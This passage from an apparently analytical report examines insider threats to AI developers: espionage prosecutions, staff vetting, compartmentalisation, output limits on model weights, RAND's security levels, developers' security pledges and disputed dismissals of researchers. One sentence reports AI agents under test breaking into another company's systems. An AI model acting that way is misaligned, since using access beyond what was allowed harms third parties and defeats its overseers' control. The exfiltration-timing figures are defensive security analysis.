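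The initiative had a better record where prosecutors had evidence of theft. Its successes included the convictions of Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation, and Zheng, the General Electric engineer. These convictions are evidence that Chinese espionage was real, but the initiative's overall results suggest that investigators who start with a person's links to China will find many undeclared links and few spies.

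The department defended the programme by noting that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state. Matthew Olsen, who ended the initiative in February 2022, said he had found no sign that bias had influenced its decisions, and that genuine security concerns had driven them. He accepted that grouping cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. Although the 80% figure explains why prosecutors paid so much attention to China, it does not justify treating a professor's incomplete form as a likely sign of espionage.

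The legal scholar Andrew Kim found disparities that predate the initiative. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), he examined 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2015, inferring their ethnicity from their names. Prosecutors failed to prove espionage or another serious crime against 22% of defendants with Asian names, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Convicted defendants with Chinese names received an average of 25 months in prison, compared with 11 months for those with Western names.

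Names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity, and a defendant who is not convicted may still be guilty. In a sample this small, chance could account for some of the 11-point gap, and more serious charges may explain some of the difference in sentences. The results still give reason to doubt that suspicion falls equally on all ethnic groups.

### Fear and departures

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89% of the whole sample wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

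The survey reached people through an Asian American scholars' organisation at the height of the controversy, so worried academics may have been more likely to answer. Those who had thought about leaving also may not have left. But Xie and colleagues also tracked moves using the addresses on scientific papers, and found that departures of Chinese-descended scientists from the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, when about two-thirds of those leaving went to China. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities probably account for part of the rise.

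AI researchers already established in the United States seem less inclined to leave: Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 out of 100 had stayed. The country may be losing more researchers before they arrive. The Economist found that 68% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were working there in 2025, up from about a third in 2019. It cited better Chinese universities, generous pay, and American visa uncertainty and suspicion. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

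The clearest public example from an AI developer is Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025 after less than a year. He wrote in a blog post that strong disagreement with Anthropic's anti-China statements accounted for about 40% of his decision. Anthropic had recently called China an adversarial nation when it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies. Yao attributed the rest to internal matters he could not discuss.

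Yao did not say that Anthropic had restricted his access or questioned his loyalty, so his case is weak evidence about the effects of a staffing rule. But if a company's public language contributed that much to one resignation, a formal ban would presumably cause more resignations. Yao moved to an American competitor. If a government rule covered every developer, the industry could not keep people that way.

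Excluding staff by nationality can also strengthen the country it is meant to guard against. The United States revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950, held him for five years under suspicion of communist sympathies, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar point about research grants, arguing that someone refused money on security grounds still has the idea and may seek funding from a foreign government. An AI researcher dismissed for holding a Chinese passport would likewise leave with whatever training methods he remembered.

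### Checks tied to the job

Just Security proposes that developers base their checks on what an employee can access. For most staff, they would check only immigration status and government watch lists. Staff who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts with foreign officials. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo vetting closer to a government security clearance, including questions about debt and foreign influence.

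If 250 of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example held such sensitive jobs, and each check took ten hours, a security team of five would finish in about 12 weeks. The checks would cover Americans too, so they would have some chance of finding a citizen in Zheng's or Abouammo's position. But questions about foreign relatives and travel affect immigrants most, and an employer that rejected everyone with a parent in Shanghai would in effect be restoring the nationality ban.

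State law can make vetting harder. When a California employer buys an investigative report on someone, it has to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons, of the counter-espionage group 2430 Group, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may offer AI companies. But an employee who loses access because of a secret file cannot correct a mistake in it, and investigators can make serious mistakes, as they did during the China Initiative. An independent appeal would reduce that danger but would mean less secrecy.

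Better vetting does little to protect an honest employee whom a state starts to threaten years after hiring. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, proposes that the government protect AI experts much as it protects witnesses. That could help a researcher who is being followed in San Francisco, but American officials cannot guard the researcher's parents in China. A developer can also help, for example by paying for an independent lawyer, arranging contact with the FBI, and moving the employee to less sensitive work on full pay while the threat lasts.

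Such help works only if the employee trusts the company enough to ask for it. CTech's *Tech titans tighten security as Chinese espionage escalates* warned that screening people because of their origin breeds resentment and drives some to employers that do not treat them as potential spies. Those who stay may decide that reporting a call from a Chinese official would only confirm their manager's suspicions.

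## Limiting access and monitoring staff

A developer can limit what any one employee could take, and improve its chances of noticing a theft, without knowing whom to suspect. These controls can apply to everyone, so they avoid the legal problems of a nationality ban, and they still help if a background check misses someone.

### How each protection works

Compartmentalisation gives each employee access only to the information their job requires. It works against planted, coerced and self-directed thieves, because a spy on the sales team has no more access to training code than an honest salesperson. A developer can also divide a secret, so that one team knows how to prepare the data and another how to adjust the training run. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit someone from each team, much as CXMT allegedly needed engineers from several specialisms to reproduce Samsung's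 process. Compartmentalisation does little to reduce the risk from the few people who have to see everything, such as research directors.

Requiring two people to approve access stops an insider from acting alone. If an engineer can copy the weights only with a colleague's consent, a state gains little by threatening the engineer's parents, and the engineer can truthfully say that the request is impossible. If one employee in 1,000 would take part in a theft and the company picks the second approver at random, the chance that both people are dishonest is one in a million. But a thief who can choose the approver will ask a friend, and busy colleagues often approve requests without reading them.

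Monitoring software flags unusual behaviour, such as a large download at night. It is best at catching people who copy a lot in a short time, as self-directed thieves often do before they leave. A patient spy who reads ten relevant documents a day is much harder to spot. False alarms also take up time, because somebody has to look into each one. In a company of 5,000, a program that wrongly flags each employee on one working day in 1,000 produces five false alarms a day. Google logged Linwei Ding's first uploads 19 months before anyone examined the records.

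Training mostly helps honest employees recognise attempts to recruit them. RAND points out that recruiters working for a state can pose as anyone and tailor their story to the employee's beliefs. For example, they might ask someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to help with a supposed plan to slow it down. Trained colleagues may also report warning signs. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking material, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, though some may have seen its significance only in hindsight.

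Exit checks are meant to catch employees who steal on their own initiative. When an employee resigns, the company can collect devices, close accounts and search its logs for unusual copying, but the search has to go back far enough. Ding resigned nearly eight months after his main uploads ended, so a search of the previous 90 days would have missed them. A search of the previous year would have found the last four months of uploads.

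### Copying a terabyte

Limits on outgoing data make large files slow to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. That is 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to copy it is:

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ bits per second

Copying a 1-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The slower connection gives the company about three months to notice the theft, and by then competitors may have nearly caught up with the model anyway.

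RAND suggests much tighter limits. In one example, researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years. In another example, up to 50 accounts each have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher would need 83 years to copy the same model, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months.

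A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still work fairly well at 4 bits per parameter, which would halve the file, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Together these reductions would cut the 93 days to under 12. RAND therefore advises companies setting a limit to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

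The servers that answer customers have to send out far more data than this, so RAND would let them return only the model's answers and never the weights. Some of the experts it consulted thought output limits would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

Even a strict limit does not protect a training method, because a page of notes is about 3 kilobytes and would pass through the 400-kilobyte limit in under half a minute. A researcher could also memorise the page and take it out without using a connection.

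### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights drew on interviews with 32 experts. It defines five security levels based on which attackers each should usually stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of who opens the weights |
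| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops; the level does not aim to stop insiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for staff with sensitive access; approval by two people; caps on access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; a ban on unauthorised devices; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
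| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2, even though such a company may be well defended against ordinary hackers. Level 3 caps the number of people with each kind of access. At most 100 can run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies. A company that kept to these caps could grow tenfold without adding anyone who can copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

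Level 3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. At Anthropic's size in September 2026, that would be about 265 people.

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach security level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it, covering staff and buildings as well as hardware and software. A separate proposal, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, argues that rules for AI data centres should be designed around AI work and interfere with it as little as possible.

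These levels concern weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out five parallel levels for training methods and other algorithmic secrets, and identifies 44 ways such secrets can leak. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even the least capable attackers could often succeed by exploiting people, for instance through casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation the main defence, to reduce both the number of places that hold a secret and the number of people who know all of it. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its methods, depending on which it thinks are in greater danger.

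### What the developers have promised

In May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for models that could help people make dangerous weapons. The change excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised insiders from the threats the standard must protect against. Previously, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process a model's weights. The standard therefore did not have to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days after the change.

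Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also plans an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or the AI systems themselves. The company describes such plans as public goals rather than hard commitments.

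The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go further. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, developers should have to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Because they concern catastrophic harm, a developer could satisfy them and still lose a valuable training method to a competitor.

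The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyber-attacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Level 2 does not cover insiders, so the framework calls for protection against them only when a model could greatly accelerate AI research, though Google may do more in practice.

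The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for layered defences and restricted access for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. Both measures would hinder insiders as well as hackers, but readers outside OpenAI cannot tell from the framework's list how much access a dishonest employee would need to get past them.

### Closed rooms and former intelligence officers

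Developers have also changed their offices. OpenAI now uses turnstiles and walls off parts of its buildings as "tented spaces", according to a Financial Times report summarised by Constantin. At Meta, other staff cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Closed rooms help protect training methods by limiting who can overhear a conversation or read a whiteboard, but they offer less protection against people who are allowed inside.

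OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in people with backgrounds in intelligence and counterintelligence. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its staff. In 2025 it also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

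OpenAI, long criticised for its internal openness, has also moved engineers to security infrastructure. Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August 2026, according to one of the people Reuters interviewed for a story carried by NDTV. That is a large share, but without knowing how many engineers moved, or for how long, it is hard to say how much they could fix.

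OpenAI also used its own models in an internal investigation and said they helped identify the person who allegedly hid a recorder in a conference room, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged in the case, denies the charge.

Anthropic employees may also have discussed sensitive matters in places that were too easy to access. In late October 2026 a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into the company's systems and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic account records.

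### The FBI's unfilled posts

A company can dismiss an employee, but it depends mostly on the FBI to search a home or follow a foreign intelligence officer. NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) reported that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices had 50% to 60% of their posts filled, and that several offices had halved their number of squads. NPR's five unnamed sources said that field offices had moved people to violent crime and immigration, the leadership's priorities, and did not blame an order to cut counterintelligence.

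The FBI called the report false and said it had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people, including some from partner agencies and state and local government. Both accounts could be true, because a task force can grow by adding local police officers while the FBI's own squads have vacancies. The bureau did not say in its reply how many posts were vacant.

Other evidence makes a shortage more plausible. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* reported that the FBI had reassigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, citing data that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, obtained from the bureau. *FBI teams that investigate foreign espionage hit by cuts, NPR finds* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the FBI has also lost more than 1,500 special agents under the current administration. Experienced people are especially hard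 to replace in counterintelligence, which takes a long time to learn.

Kash Patel, the FBI director, told Congress that the bureau had arrested more spies from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea than ever before, but NPR could not verify the claim. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that arrests are not the best measure, because exposing a whole network can be more valuable than a prosecution.

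Federal agents arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI found the recorder, so the FBI can still move quickly in a prominent case. Vacancies are more likely to hinder slow work, such as the months-long operation at GE Aviation.

### What secrecy costs research

Stricter security slows research. Under RAND's level 3, researchers could no longer read a model's weights freely, but much of the popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work internally needs that access. Some of that work is safety research, so limits meant to prevent theft could also make it harder to discover that a model is dangerous.

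Protecting methods would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues envisage isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Many AI researchers come from universities and are used to discussing their work openly. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness, both to attract staff and because discussion can lead to breakthroughs.

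A developer that wants to protect its lead has to weigh the steady loss of progress from new restrictions against the chance of losing several months at once to a thief. Suppose it is four months ahead of its rivals and the restrictions slow its research by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. It would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, and if its rivals kept up their pace, its lead would be gone in three years and four months.

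### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leak investigations can also make staff afraid to raise concerns. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company, and later shared it with some board members. By Aschenbrenner's account, reported in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

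In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but they could not establish what either had leaked. OpenAI had been advertising for an "insider risk investigator" since at least mid-January, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its security.

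OpenAI had an ordinary reason to act if he had sent out a document he knew was confidential. But if he is right about what the company told him, it punished him more severely because he had taken a security warning to the board, whose job includes hearing such warnings. The public evidence does not show which account is right. His central worry looks more reasonable now that OpenAI has moved a quarter of its production engineers to security.

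In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024), but a hotline helps only if staff trust the company that runs it.

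### Three dismissals in 2026

OpenAI faced a similar dispute after dismissing three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. It said on 1 October they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, including in work with an external organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

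Korbak said OpenAI gave his communication with METR, a non-profit evaluator, as the reason for firing him. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. The three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

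The three researchers fired by OpenAI denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over the company's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). They warned that their abrupt dismissal could discourage remaining staff from raising concerns.

OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, which may protect the researchers' privacy but prevents outsiders from checking its account.

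All three had been posting about AI safety in the weeks before their dismissal. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had tolerated such posts, which gives some support to its claim that criticism was not the reason for the dismissals. But the dismissals came within three weeks of Korbak's post, and remaining staff who do not know what the three did wrong may reasonably decide to say less.

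OpenAI has reason to control what its staff tell outsiders, even well-meaning ones. RAND warns that a foreign intelligence service could pose as a group that shares an employee's worries about AI. METR, however, was an evaluator that OpenAI had invited. A developer can reduce the confusion by listing which outside organisations its staff may talk to, and about what. It could also ask someone independent of management to review any dismissal for leaking before it takes effect. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, who could give employees an approved place to take technical concerns.

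Federal trade-secret law gives such employees only narrow protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. This does not cover disclosures to METR, which is neither, or reports that a model is dangerous when no one is suspected of breaking the law.
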